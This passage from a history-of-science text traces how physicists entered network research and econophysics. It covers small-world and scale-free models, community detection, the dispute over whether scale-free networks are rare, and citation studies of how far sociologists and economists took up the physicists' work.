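Watts conceded most of this in *The "New" Science of Networks* (2004), a review of the field for sociologists that he wrote after joining Columbia University's sociology department. He said that his and Strogatz's observations were not new in spirit to mathematical sociologists, and compared Granovetter's bridges between circles to his own shortcuts. He did claim it was new to identify a class of networks that share short paths and high clustering whatever their other details. Physicists were used to looking for this kind of universality.

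The model also supplied much of the answer that Pool and Kochen had lacked. Overlapping social circles barely lengthen the chains of acquaintances between people if a few links are random. Mark Newman and colleagues later showed that adding five shortcuts halves the average path length in any very large ring.

Watts and Strogatz's network was also a poor model of society in another respect, as the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg pointed out in 2000. Milgram's volunteers found short chains while knowing only their own acquaintances, and Kleinberg proved that people in the network could not do this efficiently. People spread over a map can do it if the chance of a link between two people falls as the square of the distance between them. The number of people between r and 2r miles away grows as r², so each such band then contains about the same share of a person's links, and whoever holds the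 message has a fair chance of knowing someone at most half as far from the target. With any other power, the search takes far longer in a large population.

### Preferential attachment

A node's degree is the number of links it has. In the random and small-world models, nearly every node has a degree close to the average. A year after the small-world paper, Barabási and Albert, two physicists at the University of Notre Dame, reported in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* that the degrees of film actors, web pages and power stations instead followed power laws, with frequency exponents of 2.3, 2.1 and about 4. (As with avalanches, these are one larger than the tail exponents.) They called such networks "scale-free".

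Their explanation has two ingredients. The network grows by one node at a time, each bringing m links, and a new link attaches to an old node with a probability proportional to that node's degree. After t steps there are mt links, and so 2mt link ends. A node of degree k therefore attracts each new link with probability k/(2mt), and m of them arrive per step, so

dk/dt = k/(2t), which gives k = m√(t/s)

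for a node that joined at step s. A node has more than k links only if it joined before step m²t/k². Nodes join at a steady rate, so

Pr(degree > k) = m²/k².

The tail exponent is 2 and the frequency exponent is 3 for any m. With m = 2, the node that joined at step 100 has about 20 links by step 10,000, and 1% of nodes have more. When Barabási and Albert removed preference but kept growth, the distribution became exponential, with no large hubs. They also tried preference with a fixed number of nodes, but the distribution never stabilized because links kept accumulating until every node was joined to every other.

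Barabási and Albert called their model "the first successful mechanism accounting for the scale-invariant nature of real networks", but it was not the first. César Hidalgo's 2018 review, *Disconnected Fragmented or United*, traces preferential attachment to the statisticians John Willis and Udny Yule in 1922 and lists several rediscoveries. In Herbert Simon's 1955 version, an author writes a text in which each next word is new with probability a and otherwise repeats an old word, chosen with probability proportional to its past uses. The distribution of word frequencies then has a tail exponent of 1/(1 − a). In Barabási and Albert's model, half of the new link ends belong to the new node and half to old ones, so a is one half and the tail exponent is 2. Watts therefore describes their model as a special case of Simon's.

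Derek de Solla Price, who trained as a physicist before becoming a historian of science, had already applied the idea to a network. In 1965 he reported in *Science* that citations between papers follow a power law. In 1976 he explained the pattern by "cumulative advantage", in which a paper attracts new citations in proportion to the number it already has plus one, so that uncited papers can also gain citations. When Barabási and Albert later published in *Science*, they cited the physicist Sidney Redner's 1998 study of citations, but neither Price nor Simon.

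In 2001 Redner and Paul Krapivsky showed that hubs can grow even when newcomers to a network do not know which nodes are popular. If newcomers pick a node at random and sometimes link to one of its neighbours instead, hubs gain links because they are neighbours of many nodes. Watts notes that this model, too, turned out to be mathematically identical to Simon's. Redner and Krapivsky's wealth model had already repeated John Angle's by coincidence.

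Barabási and Albert showed that growth and preferential attachment both matter, and claimed that one mechanism shapes networks of very different kinds. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) attributes their paper's influence partly to its timing, since it appeared just as the internet was producing large networks and the data to study them. The same review notes that researchers often take a power law in a network as evidence of preferential attachment, much as others had taken any power law as a sign of criticality.

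### Centrality, roles and communities

Sociologists had also built tools to describe a person's position in a network. In 1972 Phillip Bonacich developed a measure that treats people as central if they have ties to other central people, and Google's founders later ranked web pages in a closely related way. Linton Freeman's "betweenness", from 1977, counts how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others. In the 1970s Harrison White, who had earned doctorates in theoretical physics and then sociology, developed blockmodels with his students. These group people who have the same pattern of ties to everyone else, even if they have no ties to each other, as the foremen of separate factories might.

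Physicists' best-known tool builds on Freeman's betweenness measure. In 2002 Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman calculated betweenness for links instead of people to find communities, which are groups with many links inside and few between them. Suppose a single link joins two triangles of friends. That link lies on the shortest path for all nine pairs that span the triangles. Each link between a bridging friend and another member of the same triangle lies on four shortest paths, and the remaining link in each triangle lies on one. Removing the link with the highest betweenness separates the two communities. In larger networks the procedure recalculates betweenness after every removal.

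Girvan and Newman then needed a rule for when to stop cutting links. They defined modularity as the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share expected if links were random and every node kept its degree. For the two triangles it is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36, while treating all six people as one community gives zero. The method worked much better than older clustering techniques, which tended to leave people with few links outside the groups they belonged to. A common test case was an anthropologist's record of a karate club that had split in two.

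A later result shows more clearly what physics could add. In 1983 statisticians had turned blockmodels into a probability model, with one chance of a link inside a group and another chance between groups. In 2011 Aurelien Decelle, Florent Krzakala, Cristopher Moore and Lenka Zdeborová analysed this model with methods from the physics of disordered magnets and predicted a sharp limit. In a large network with two equal groups and an average of c friends per person, an algorithm can detect the groups only if people's friends inside their own group outnumber those outside by more than √c on average. If people average nine friends, more than six must be in their own group. Below that limit, the groups exist but no method can find them. Mathematicians later proved the prediction, confirming that a phase transition was the right idea for a model that social scientists had invented.

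### The complaints and the answers

Bonacich titled his 2004 review of popular books by Barabási and Watts "The Invasion of the Physicists". The title is harsher than his opinion of Watts, at least. Reviewing *Six Degrees*, Bonacich credited Watts with introducing sociologists to "an exciting set of new mathematical tools".

Freeman objected that physicists had reinvented established tools and rediscovered established results. But his 2008 paper "Going the Wrong Way on a One-Way Street" described the spread of centrality from social science into physics and biology. The title refers to his view that ideas usually travelled in the other direction. John Scott, who wrote a standard handbook on social network analysis, complained in 2011 that the newcomers had neglected decades of sociological research, and called for cooperation between the disciplines.

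Some complaints were about publicity. Hargittai (2005), in *Isolated social networkers*, mocked a physics paper on the Eurovision Song Contest because a colleague on her group blog had reported similar findings more than a year earlier. "So much for this being 'new research'," she wrote. Shalizi joined the argument that followed, and recalls in *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* that his physicist friends thanked him for defending them, while his social-scientist friends were glad he had put the physicists in their place.

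The physicists defended their work on the grounds of scale, computation and dynamics. Sociologists had mostly studied groups of dozens or hundreds of people, whom they could interview. In 2001 Newman mapped the collaborations of about 1.5 million biomedical authors. Networks of that size need fast algorithms, and researchers need large networks to test whether paths stay short as a population grows.

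The case for dynamics was more mixed. In the simplest epidemic model, a disease spreads if its infectiousness exceeds

(average degree) / (average squared degree).

If everyone has ten contacts, the epidemic threshold is 1/10. If nine people in ten have five contacts and the tenth has 55, the average is still ten, but the threshold falls to about 1/33. In 2001 Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed that in an infinite scale-free network with a frequency exponent below 3, the threshold falls to zero, so even a mild disease can spread. Physicists celebrated the result, but Roy Anderson and Robert May had found its equivalent in 1988 while studying HIV. May was a physicist who had become an ecologist, so, as with Price and White, the physicists had a predecessor who had also trained in physics but joined the host field much earlier.

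Watts himself raised a sociologist's objection, that a link can mean almost anything. Appearing in the same film, sitting on the same board and writing a paper together are different relationships, and one can learn little from the network alone about what passes between the people. He said of his former colleagues that "physicists may be marvelous technicians, but they are mediocre sociologists". He thought they needed sociologists to interpret their results and suggest what was worth measuring.

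### Are scale-free networks rare?

The new field's boldest claim was universality. In his 2002 book *Linked*, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018), Barabási wrote that "amazingly simple and far-reaching natural laws" govern all complex networks. But in 2000 Luís Amaral and colleagues had already shown that the power grid, one of Barabási and Albert's original examples, did not follow a power law. Watts found that a much-cited internet study reported a power law for routers even though no router in its data had more than 40 connections and its own figures implied a finite variance.

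In 2001 Fredrik Liljeros and colleagues, a team of sociologists and physicists, reported that numbers of sexual partners in Sweden followed a power law. If the variance were infinite, reducing the average number of partners would never stop an epidemic. James Jones and Mark Handcock replied in 2003, using formal statistics, that the data pointed to a finite variance, so there was a threshold below which an epidemic would die out.

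Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, made the first broad test. They took 928 data sets from an index covering biology, technology, transport, information and society, and reduced each to one or more simple networks. A directed network, for example, gives three lists of degrees, for incoming links, outgoing links and all links. They then applied the method that Clauset had helped to devise for testing power laws, and sorted the data sets by strength of evidence:

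- Super-weak: in at least half of a data set's lists, no rival curve beats the power law, which may itself fit badly.
- Weakest: in at least half of the lists, the test does not reject the power law.
- Strongest: at least 90% of the lists pass the test, with a frequency exponent between 2 and 3 and 50 or more nodes in the tail, and no rival wins in at least 95%.

| Networks | Strongest | Weakest | Super-weak | No evidence |
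|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 29% | 46% | 49% |
| Biological | 6% | 19% | 33% | 63% |
| Social | 0% | 48% | 41% | 50% |
| Technological | 1% | 42% | 90% | 8% |

The categories overlap, and there are intermediate ones, so the rows do not add up to 100%. The log-normal curve fitted better than the power law in 48% of data sets and worse in 12%, with the rest undecided.

Two features of the design lowered the scores. Networks of fungi and slime moulds made up 28% of the collection, and none was scale-free, which is unsurprising for organisms that spread across a surface. Without them, the "strongest" share rises only to 5%, but the "weakest" share rises to 40%. The 90% rule was also too strict for directed networks. If every new paper cites about the same number of others, outgoing links can't follow a power law, so even a citation network built by preferential attachment fails the rule.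 When Broido and Clauset required only one list per data set to qualify, the top category rose from 4% to 18%, which is a fairer figure but still far from universal.

Barabási (2018), in *Love is All You Need*, argued that the preprint version failed conceptually and technically. He said that researchers had understood within months of the 1999 paper why real networks depart from the simple model, and that a random network fits the data far worse than a power law does. Northwestern University's *Scale-free Networks Are Rare* quotes his remark on Twitter that every few years someone is shocked to find that "a pure power law does not fit many networks". Specialists did know this, but it is a weaker claim than the one in *Linked*, and Broido and Clauset had tested alternatives with fat tails as well as thin ones.

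Other defenders of scale-free networks changed the definition. As *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) explains, one group accepted any distribution that approaches a power law at the largest degrees, however it behaves elsewhere, and concluded that scale-free networks are not rare. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) used a method from the study of critical points, which takes random samples of different sizes from a network and checks whether their degree distributions follow one curve after rescaling. Many real networks passed this test. *Scale-Free Networks beyond Power-Law Degree Distribution* (2023) bases its criterion on links instead of nodes and proves that this criterion is weaker than the old one.

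*Beyond the Power Law* (2023) found that the statistical test tends to reject samples that do come from a power law. More than 300 lists of degrees passed a different test, an improvement but still a small share of the 3,662 that Broido and Clauset had examined. Work on the method continues, and *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) concerns the step that chooses where the tail begins.

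Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, describes two camps. One thinks of scale-freeness as an ideal that a growing network approaches at infinite size, and the other as a property of a finite network. On the first view, a network that fails a test might still pass once it has grown, so the claim that it is scale-free is very hard to refute, particularly where nobody has recorded its growth. For most practical purposes the camps need not agree, since hubs speed up epidemics whether the tail of the degree distribution is a power law or a log-normal. Holme cares more about whether a tail is heavy than about whether a power law fits it.

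### A partial merger

At Columbia, Watts did what the complaints implied physicists should do and ran experiments on questions that sociologists already cared about. In 2003 he, Peter Dodds and Roby Muhamad repeated Milgram's study by email with more than 60,000 people and 18 targets in 13 countries. Only 384 of some 24,000 chains reached their targets, but after allowing for the broken chains they estimated a typical length of five to seven steps.

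Three years later Matthew Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested cumulative advantage with a website where about 14,000 people could download songs by unknown bands. They divided some visitors into eight separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Hits were bigger in these groups than among visitors who saw no counts, and different songs became the most popular in different groups. The best songs seldom did badly, but beyond that success was hard to predict. Comparing the groups separated quality from luck in a way that fitting a curve to a finished network could not.

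The two fields' institutions came together more slowly. In 2013 Cambridge University Press launched the journal *Network Science* with editors from computing, psychology and statistics, and Oxford University Press started the *Journal of Complex Networks*. The sociologists' annual Sunbelt conference and the physicists' NetSci held a joint online meeting in 2021. By 2025 they were meeting separately again, Sunbelt in Paris and NetSci in Maastricht.

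Methods have moved between fields more than researchers have. Faster descendants of Girvan and Newman's approach, such as the Louvain and Leiden algorithms, are now standard in network software, and biologists use them to sort cells by their gene activity. Sociologists also use these algorithms, but to explain why particular people form ties, they more often use exponential random graph models, which physicists use much less. These models descend partly from Rapoport's biased nets and estimate how much a shared friend, for example, raises the chance of a tie.

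The two groups also still tell different histories. Girvan, in *How the Small-World Model Transformed How We Think about Connectivity*, writes that people widely credit Watts and Strogatz's 1998 paper with starting network science as it exists today. Freeman's history of social network analysis starts the modern field with the psychiatrist Jacob Moreno, who mapped friendships among schoolchildren in the early 1930s.

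## Where the migrants published and who cited them

The physicists and sociologists who tell different histories of network research also tend to cite different papers. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, can measure this separation. In the extreme case, called citation isolation, a literature mostly cites itself and is seldom cited by the field that studies the same subject.

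### How to measure isolation

Suppose physicists write 100 papers about markets, with 20 references each. Of the 2,000 references, 600 go to other papers in the group, 1,000 to the rest of physics and 400 to economics. Later the papers receive 1,000 citations, made up of the same 600 from inside the group, 300 from other physicists and 100 from economists. An analyst could then report any of these figures:

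- 30% of the group's references stay inside the group.
- 20% of its references go to economics.
- 10% of the citations it receives come from economists, or 25% if the analyst leaves out the group's citations of itself.
- If economists made a million references in the same years, one in 10,000 went to the physicists.

The last two lines describe the same 100 citations, which look like a fair-sized audience to the physicists but negligible to economists. A claim that a host field "ignored" someone therefore means little without the total number of citations used for comparison.

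Two other measures use references that papers have in common. Take four new papers and the older works they cite:

| New paper | Older works cited |
|---|---|
| Physicist 1 | A, B |
| Physicist 2 | A, B, C |
| Economist 1 | C, D |
| Economist 2 | D, E |

Bibliographic coupling links new papers that share references. The two physicists share two references, the second physicist and the first economist share one, and the first physicist shares none with either economist. Co-citation links older works that later papers cite together. A and B are cited together twice, C and D once, and A and D never. Only work C connects the two groups.

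Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues (2012), in *Complex Systems Science*, preferred bibliographic coupling, which links papers that share references, because it gives every paper equal weight and works for papers too recent to have been cited. But coupling doesn't show that two groups read each other's work, since they may only cite the same statistics handbook.

Economists seldom cite other disciplines, so a low citation rate for physicists does not by itself show that economists treated them differently from other outsiders. In 2015 Marion Fourcade, Etienne Ollion and Yann Algan compared citations in leading journals from 2000 to 2009. The top 25 economics journals received 2.3% of the references in the *American Sociological Review*, while the top 25 sociology journals received 0.3% of those in the *American Economic Review*.

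Citation counts miss some kinds of influence, because a trader who changes how he estimates risk has no reason to write a paper about it. In *When Financial Economics influences Physics*, a draft for an economists' conference, Jovanovic, Mantegna and Schinckus (2018) report that several trading-room managers said physicists' methods had changed how their firms analyse financial data, for instance in hedging and choosing portfolios. This is limited evidence, since it comes from only a few managers and Mantegna helped to found econophysics, but citation counts could not have captured this influence. Counts can also overstate acceptance. When the four economists published "Worrying Trends in Econophysics", the papers they criticised gained citations.

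### Econophysics

The historian of science Yves Gingras and the finance scholar Christophe Schinckus made an early attempt to map the field with these tools. In *The Institutionalization of Econophysics in the Shadow of Physics* (2012), they identified a core of authors and examined which disciplines the field was closest to. They concluded that econophysicists had built a recognisable specialty, but within physics.

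Schinckus and Franck Jovanovic, a historian of financial economics, also tracked the use of the word "econophysics" in *Physica A*, the physics journal that published most of the work. In 2013 they reported that the word appeared in almost none of the journal's articles in 1996, 18% in 2004 and 20% in 2007.

The fullest count is in *Growth and dynamics of Econophysics* (2020), for which Sharma and Khurana searched the Web of Science, a large index of journals, for papers from 2000 to 2019 that matched the keyword "econophysics". Of the 1,437 papers they kept, 739 (51%) had appeared in *Physica A*. *Physical Review E*, another physics journal, had published only 34, but these received a median of 20 citations, compared with 10 for those in *Physica A*.

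The two counts of *Physica A* are hard to reconcile. Sharma and Khurana's figure works out at about 37 papers a year. That would be a fifth of the journal only if it published fewer than 200 papers a year, and it publishes several times that. Jovanovic and Schinckus probably counted papers that mention the word anywhere in the text, while a database search covers little beyond titles, abstracts and keywords. Jovanovic and Schinckus's percentages show how common the subject was in the journal, not the share of articles about markets.

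Sharma and Khurana also sorted the references by discipline, and 31% were to physics and 16% to economics. These shares are approximate because they could find only 74% of the references in the database, which covers books poorly. Still, the 16% is hard to reconcile with the complaint that econophysicists never read economists. Sharma and Khurana did not sort the citations that the papers received by discipline, so their data doesn't show how often economists cited econophysicists in return. They did count how often authors cited themselves, which was common in the first five years after publication and mattered less later, but this doesn't measure how often econophysicists cited one another.

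Searching for the label "econophysics" makes the field look more isolated than it is, because the papers that use the label are those most likely to be addressed to other physicists. An author who wants economists to read a paper has good reason to leave the word out, and much of the best work does not use it. A search for the label can easily miss, for example, the theory of large trades that Gabaix and the Boston physicists published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

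Sharma and Khurana found 1,834 authors who had written a paper with somebody else. The largest connected group has 547 of them, or 30%, and the "small world" that Sharma and Khurana described, in which any two authors are about five steps apart, exists only inside that group. The rest belong to smaller groups with no path between them. In Newman's network of biomedical authors, the largest group held more than 90%. Economists were closer to the econophysicists. Sanjeev Goyal and colleagues found in 2006 that the largest group of economists in the 1990s held about 40%.

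### Which works the physicists cite

The physicists' references are better evidence than journal titles of whom they were talking to. The physicist Pablo Jensen, who also worked on the complex-systems study with Grauwin, argues in *The politics of physicists' social models* (2019) that such models may correct our intuitions about social mechanisms but have doubtful relevance to real societies. A supplement, *Clusters ID Cards*, sorts several thousand papers into clusters by bibliographic coupling, linking two papers if they share more than three references. Three of the largest clusters cover networks, markets and "opinion dynamics", models in which simulated people change their views as they meet others.

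| Cluster | Papers | Share in *Physica A* | Articles from social-science journals among the 20 most cited works | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 1,623 | 26% | 0 | 44 |
| Markets | 1,284 | 59% | 4 | 17 |
| Opinions | 1,191 | 17% | 1 | 13 |

Nearly all the papers are from physics journals, probably by design, so the third column can't show that physicists avoided other outlets. The fourth column is more informative. About a quarter of the network papers have the word "social" in their titles, yet the 20 works the cluster cites most include nothing by Granovetter, Freeman, White or any other social network analyst. Almost all 20 are by physicists and mathematicians. Barabási and Albert's 1999 paper and Watts and Strogatz's 1998 paper are each cited by about 40% of the cluster. None of the ten journals the cluster cites most is from the social sciences.

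The market papers look less isolated. About 87% cite *Physica A*, but 21% cite *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal. The four economics articles on their list are Mandelbrot's on cotton prices (1963), Fama's survey of how well prices reflect information (1970), Black and Scholes on options (1973), and a model of herding by Rama Cont and Bouchaud (2000), who both came from physics. The list also includes Pareto's economics treatise of 1897 but not Engle's model of changing volatility, which by then was standard in empirical finance. This fits the complaint that the newcomers were arguing with economics that was several decades old.

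In the opinion cluster, 70% of the papers cite the review by Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto. The one article from a social-science journal is political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of how cultures spread. A newcomer who follows these references will learn a lot about how physicists model opinions but very little about how anyone has measured them.

### Who cites whom in network research

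These counts cover only what physicists cite. In his 2004 history of social network analysis, Linton Freeman mapped who cited whom on both sides of the small-world literature. He found that social network analysts and physicists formed separate clusters, with few citations between them. The map covers only the first few years after 1998, when sociologists had hardly had time to respond in print.

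Later data show more contact between physicists and social scientists, at least in citations. In 2019 Daria Maltseva and Vladimir Batagelj analysed more than 70,000 publications, found mainly by searching for the term "social network". To identify the works on which later research depends, they traced the routes through the citation network that connect the most papers. Social scientists wrote most of the important works early on, and physicists became prominent from the 2000s. Biologists who study the social networks of animals joined them as another group of outsiders in the 2010s. Maltseva and Batagelj used Bonacich's word, "invasions", to describe the field. But if physicists' papers lie on the main routes through the literature, their invasion did not leave two separate fields.

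Some sociologists also used the physicists' measures. In 2005 Brian Uzzi and Jarrett Spiro published a study of Broadway musicals in the *American Journal of Sociology*, addressing a question from their own field about what makes teams creative. They used Watts and Strogatz's two measures, path length and clustering, to describe how closely each season's artists were connected. Shows did better as the network came to resemble a small world, up to a point, after which they did worse.

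In his review of network science, César Hidalgo attributes the remaining gap partly to different questions. He argues that social scientists want to know how particular social and economic circumstances create ties and what those ties do to people, while natural scientists look for features of networks that don't depend on the circumstances. His review compares the two literatures but doesn't count citations. If he is right, ignorance of each other's work explains only part of the gap. A sociologist who wants to know why two pupils became friends learns little from a law that also holds for power grids, and needn't cite it. But this doesn't excuse failing to cite predecessors who asked the same question, such as Price and Simon, whom Barabási and Albert left out.

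### Complexity science and agent-based economics

Grauwin and colleagues asked what, if anything, holds complexity science together. They collected about 215,000 papers by searching for terms such as "self-organization", "chaos" and "econophysics", and grouped those from 2000 to 2008 into subfields by shared references. To find works that connect many subfields, they calculated what proportion of the links between each pair a given work explained, then added up the proportions.

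Papers in the database cited Bak's 1987 sandpile paper more than any other work, 2,131 times. *Numerical Recipes*, a series of books of computer routines, connected the most subfields. Most of the other connecting works were mathematical handbooks or guides to data analysis, but some were about self-organization, which Grauwin and colleagues call an approach rather than a predictive theory. They concluded that no universal theory unites the field, although some in Santa Fe had hoped for general laws.

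Their figures also show how closely knit each subfield is. Two papers picked at random from the complex-networks subfield share on average about one reference in 22. The figure is one in 96 for econophysics, which had 738 papers, one in 199 for self-organized criticality, and about one in 1,850 for ecology. A closely knit subfield may be isolated, or it may be young and agreed on its founding papers, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

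Disciplines came into contact through small groups. Grauwin and colleagues borrow the historian Peter Galison's term "trading zone", a place where people from different cultures develop a simplified common language to do business. Their clearest example is the analysis of data from DNA chips, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Papers on this were 2.3% of the neural-network literature but accounted for 46% of its connections to biology. Computer scientists had methods for analysing data that biologists couldn't handle.

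More recent work suggests that the search for general principles has faded. *The evolution of Complexity co-occurring keywords* (Araújo, Abreu and Louçã, 2023) examined the keywords authors list alongside "complexity" in seven scientific fields. The number of papers grew considerably, and the keywords generally moved from foundational concepts towards specific applications.

*Reconciling complexities* (2018) makes a stronger claim of separation, between complex-systems research and systems engineering, the discipline of designing large technical systems. Its network starts with one paper from each side, adds the papers that cite them, and then adds the papers that cite those. The network's modularity, a measure of how strongly it divides into groups, is 0.59. That is high, but so is the modularity of almost any network this sparse. It has 4,183 links among 4,019 papers, barely more than the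 4,018 needed to connect them, so the method would have shown a division whichever two papers it started from.

The best figure for agent-based economics is still Leombruni and Richiardi's count of eight articles in the leading economics journals. It measures only publication and ends well before the method's recent successes.

### Publishing without economists' approval

A physicist could have a successful career in econophysics even if no economist read the work. Physics departments hired and promoted people for publishing in physics journals, and most econophysicists stayed in those departments. In the market cluster of Jensen's data, 23% of the papers list a physics department address and 6% list an economics department address. Young economists had little incentive to publish in physics journals. James Heckman and Sidharth Moktan showed in 2020 that tenure in American economics departments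 depends strongly on publishing in five journals, and a paper in *Physica A* counted for little there.

This arrangement suited established physicists better than their students. *International Centre for Social Complexity, Econophysics & Sociophysics Studies* (2018), a proposal for a new institute, lists courses at universities including Bern, Leiden, London, Paris and Tufts, but notes that few universities had created posts for the subject. The exceptions in econophysics were Leiden and London. Students could earn a doctorate by studying markets, but then had to find work in another area of physics or in a bank.

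Referees also came from physics. H. Eugene Stanley, who had more co-authors than anyone else in Sharma and Khurana's network, was for many years an editor of *Physica A*. His position was similar to Rashevsky's at the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics* but weaker, since *Physica A* had several editors and covered all of statistical physics. Its referees could check a derivation or a simulation but were less likely to know what Jansen and de Vries had published about stock returns.

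The short format made the work quick to publish. Gabaix and the Boston physicists set out their theory of large price movements in four pages of *Nature* in 2003. The version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* appeared three years later and ran to 44 pages. By the late 1990s the leading economics journals typically took more than a year to accept a paper, and some took more than two, according to a 2002 study by Glenn Ellison. Much of that time went on revisions that referees demanded, including comparisons with rival explanations. The longer version of Gabaix's paper explains why traders behave as the theory requires, which the shorter one mostly left out.

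Preprints let physicists share results without even the delay of a physics journal. They had posted unrefereed papers on the server arXiv since 1991, and it added sections for quantitative finance in 2008 and economics in 2017. Economists had long circulated working papers too, but through their own series and websites, and each group seldom looked where the other posted.

### Refuge or missing correction

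Roehner and other physicists see the separate journals as a refuge from an economics profession that would have refused to publish their work. The direct evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Arthur's six years of rejections are the best-documented case, but he was working inside economics. It is easier to show that the separate journals let physicists publish a regularity first and look for the explanation later. Economists generally expect an author to explain a pattern in terms of individuals' choices, which they call giving it micro-foundations.

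Jovanovic and colleagues argue that this position outside finance made dialogue difficult but was fruitful for research. Their best example is the use of random matrices to separate information from noise in share correlations, which stimulated new work on random matrices in physics. They also think physicists learned from economists to be more careful with statistics. Network researchers, for instance, began to test whether a link was stronger than chance would produce before treating it as meaningful. The argument would be stronger with an example of research that economists' referees had blocked, since a finance journal might well have accepted the correlation papers of 1999.

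The opposite reading is that the physicists lost the people best placed to correct them, and there are definite cases of this. In 1998, a referee who knew the sociology of inequality could have told Ispolatov, Krapivsky and Redner about John Angle's model. A financial econometrician would have asked Stanley's group in Boston to compare the cubic law with earlier estimates. The damage was smaller in the second case, because Stanley's group was citing Lux's work on tail exponents within a year. Physicists went on developing Angle's model for years without knowing it was his.

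Physics journals were not solely to blame. *Science* published Barabási and Albert's paper without a reference to Price, and *Nature* published the paper that mistook an effect of interpolation for a pattern in the fossil record. Editors of general journals could have asked a sociologist or a geologist to review such papers, but evidently they either didn't or chose the wrong one. *Physica A* did publish criticism, including "Worrying Trends in Econophysics" and Leombruni and Richiardi's account of why economists distrusted simulations. But by then the papers under discussion had been out for years, and criticism after publication depends on somebody in the host field caring enough to write it.

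A journal with editors and referees from both sides avoids part of this trade-off. *Quantitative Finance*, founded in 2001 with Doyne Farmer as one of its first editors, let physicists reach readers in finance without recasting their work as economic theory. It published Farmer and Lillo's criticism of the theory of Gabaix and the Boston group in 2004, along with the reply, a year after the theory appeared. A fifth of the market papers in Jensen's data cite the journal. In 2016 the *International Review of Financial Analysis*, a finance journal, marked the twentieth anniversary of econophysics with an editorial by Stanley, McCauley, Roehner and Schinckus. By then, physicists who had once depended on *Physica A* could make their case to finance researchers directly.

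## Why some of the work was accepted and some was not

Host fields accepted some of the eight migrations much more fully than others. The table below compares all eight, with a column for each of the four senses of acceptance (use, publication, citation and posts). The entries in those four columns are rough judgements, because nobody has measured the eight cases on a common scale.

| Case | New | Earlier work | Data | Host-field co-authors | Main venue | Practical users | Host journals | Host citations | Host posts |
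|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical biophysics | Neurons as logic units | Blair's nerve formula | Sparse | A few | Its own *Bulletin* | Computer scientists | Some | Mostly one paper | Many, decades later |
| Self-organized criticality | Systems that tune themselves | Theories of 1/f noise | Good for rice, disputed for brains, poor for extinctions | Some | Physics journals, *Nature* | Few | Many in neuroscience | Many in neuroscience | Some |
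| General laws of complexity | Edge of chaos, theory of metabolic rate | Kleiber's 3/4 pattern | Simulations, but measurements for metabolism | On metabolism | *Science*, *Complex Systems* | Neural-network engineers | Many in ecology | Many in ecology | Few |
| Fat-tailed returns | The far tail, across thousands of companies | Exponents of 3 to 5 | Excellent | None at first | Physics journals | Builders of simulated markets | Few | Some | Few |
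| Wealth, crashes and correlations | Noise limit for correlations | Angle's exchange model | Good for shares, indirect for wealth, scarce for crashes | Few | Physics journals | Investors, for correlations | Few | Some, for correlations | Few |
| Price impact | Slow decay of order persistence, fading impact | Traders' square-root rule | Excellent | Some | Physics journals, *Quantitative Finance* | Trading firms | Some | Some | Few |
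| Agent-based economics | Simulations of a whole economy | Schelling's segregation model | Little at first, then official statistics | From the start | Specialist journals | Central banks | Few leading ones | Nobody has counted | Some |
| Network science | Community detection and its limits | Simon, Price, Rapoport | Large | Few at first | *Nature*, *Science*, physics journals | Biologists, software makers | Many | Many | Some |

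Good data did not guarantee acceptance, as the work on fat tails shows. Having co-authors from the host field was more often associated with publication there, but agent-based economics had little success in leading journals despite having such co-authors, and network science succeeded with few of them. Researchers in a host field may prefer to join projects that already look promising, in which case the co-authors are partly a result of acceptance.

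### Closed host fields

One explanation is that host fields exclude outsiders, and economics is the obvious candidate. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) reports that 81% of citations in economics journals in 1997 were to work in economics. The within-field share was 59% in political science, 53% in anthropology and 52% in sociology.

Economics was also the hardest of these fields to enter from outside. In 2003 Shin-Kap Han compared hiring in seven disciplines and found that departments in all of them hired mainly from departments of equal or higher rank, but that economics had the clearest ranking and followed it most strictly. A physics department has no place in that ranking, so a physicist without an economics doctorate had little chance of a post. Journal authorship was concentrated too. Graduates of the top five departments made up 58% of authors in the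 *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, compared with 35% in the *American Journal of Sociology*.

In a 2006 survey of professors, 57% of economists disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with 25% of sociologists. But 87% of finance professors agreed, the highest share in any field reported, and finance is the field that much of econophysics moved into. The survey approached only 100 people in each field, and most of the economists and finance professors did not reply.

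Economics also began to open to other disciplines at about the time econophysics started. *Other Fields Show Rising Interest in Economics Research*, an NBER summary of the 2017 paper *Inside Job or Deep Impact* by the economist Joshua Angrist and colleagues, reports that economists became more likely to cite other social sciences from around 1990. *The interdisciplinarity of economics*, by Truc, Santerre and colleagues (2023), confirms the opening but finds that it mainly favoured management and environmental research. The share of economists' references that went to other disciplines rose from 25% in 2000 to 46% in 2018, but only from 18% to 21% in five leading journals. Physicists who wanted the attention of the most influential economists therefore faced a field that had hardly opened.

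None of these figures shows that economists treated physicists worse than other outsiders. Roehner's story about Harvard in 1998 is about physicists, but it is one visitor's recollection of one department. Helbing and Balietti argue that mainstream theory has become a norm and that economists punish departures from it. They add that unorthodox economists also get little attention, which suggests that the barrier is to certain ideas rather than to physicists.

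Economists have welcomed physicists who retrained in economics. Jan Tinbergen, who shared the first Nobel prize in economics, wrote his doctoral thesis under the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. Robert Engle, whose model of changing volatility became standard in finance, studied physics before economics.

Agent-based economics fits the closure explanation best. Economists took part from the start, so ignorance of economics can't be the main reason leading journals published almost none of it for so long. But economists' complaint about the models' free parameters was reasonable, so closure probably wasn't the only reason.

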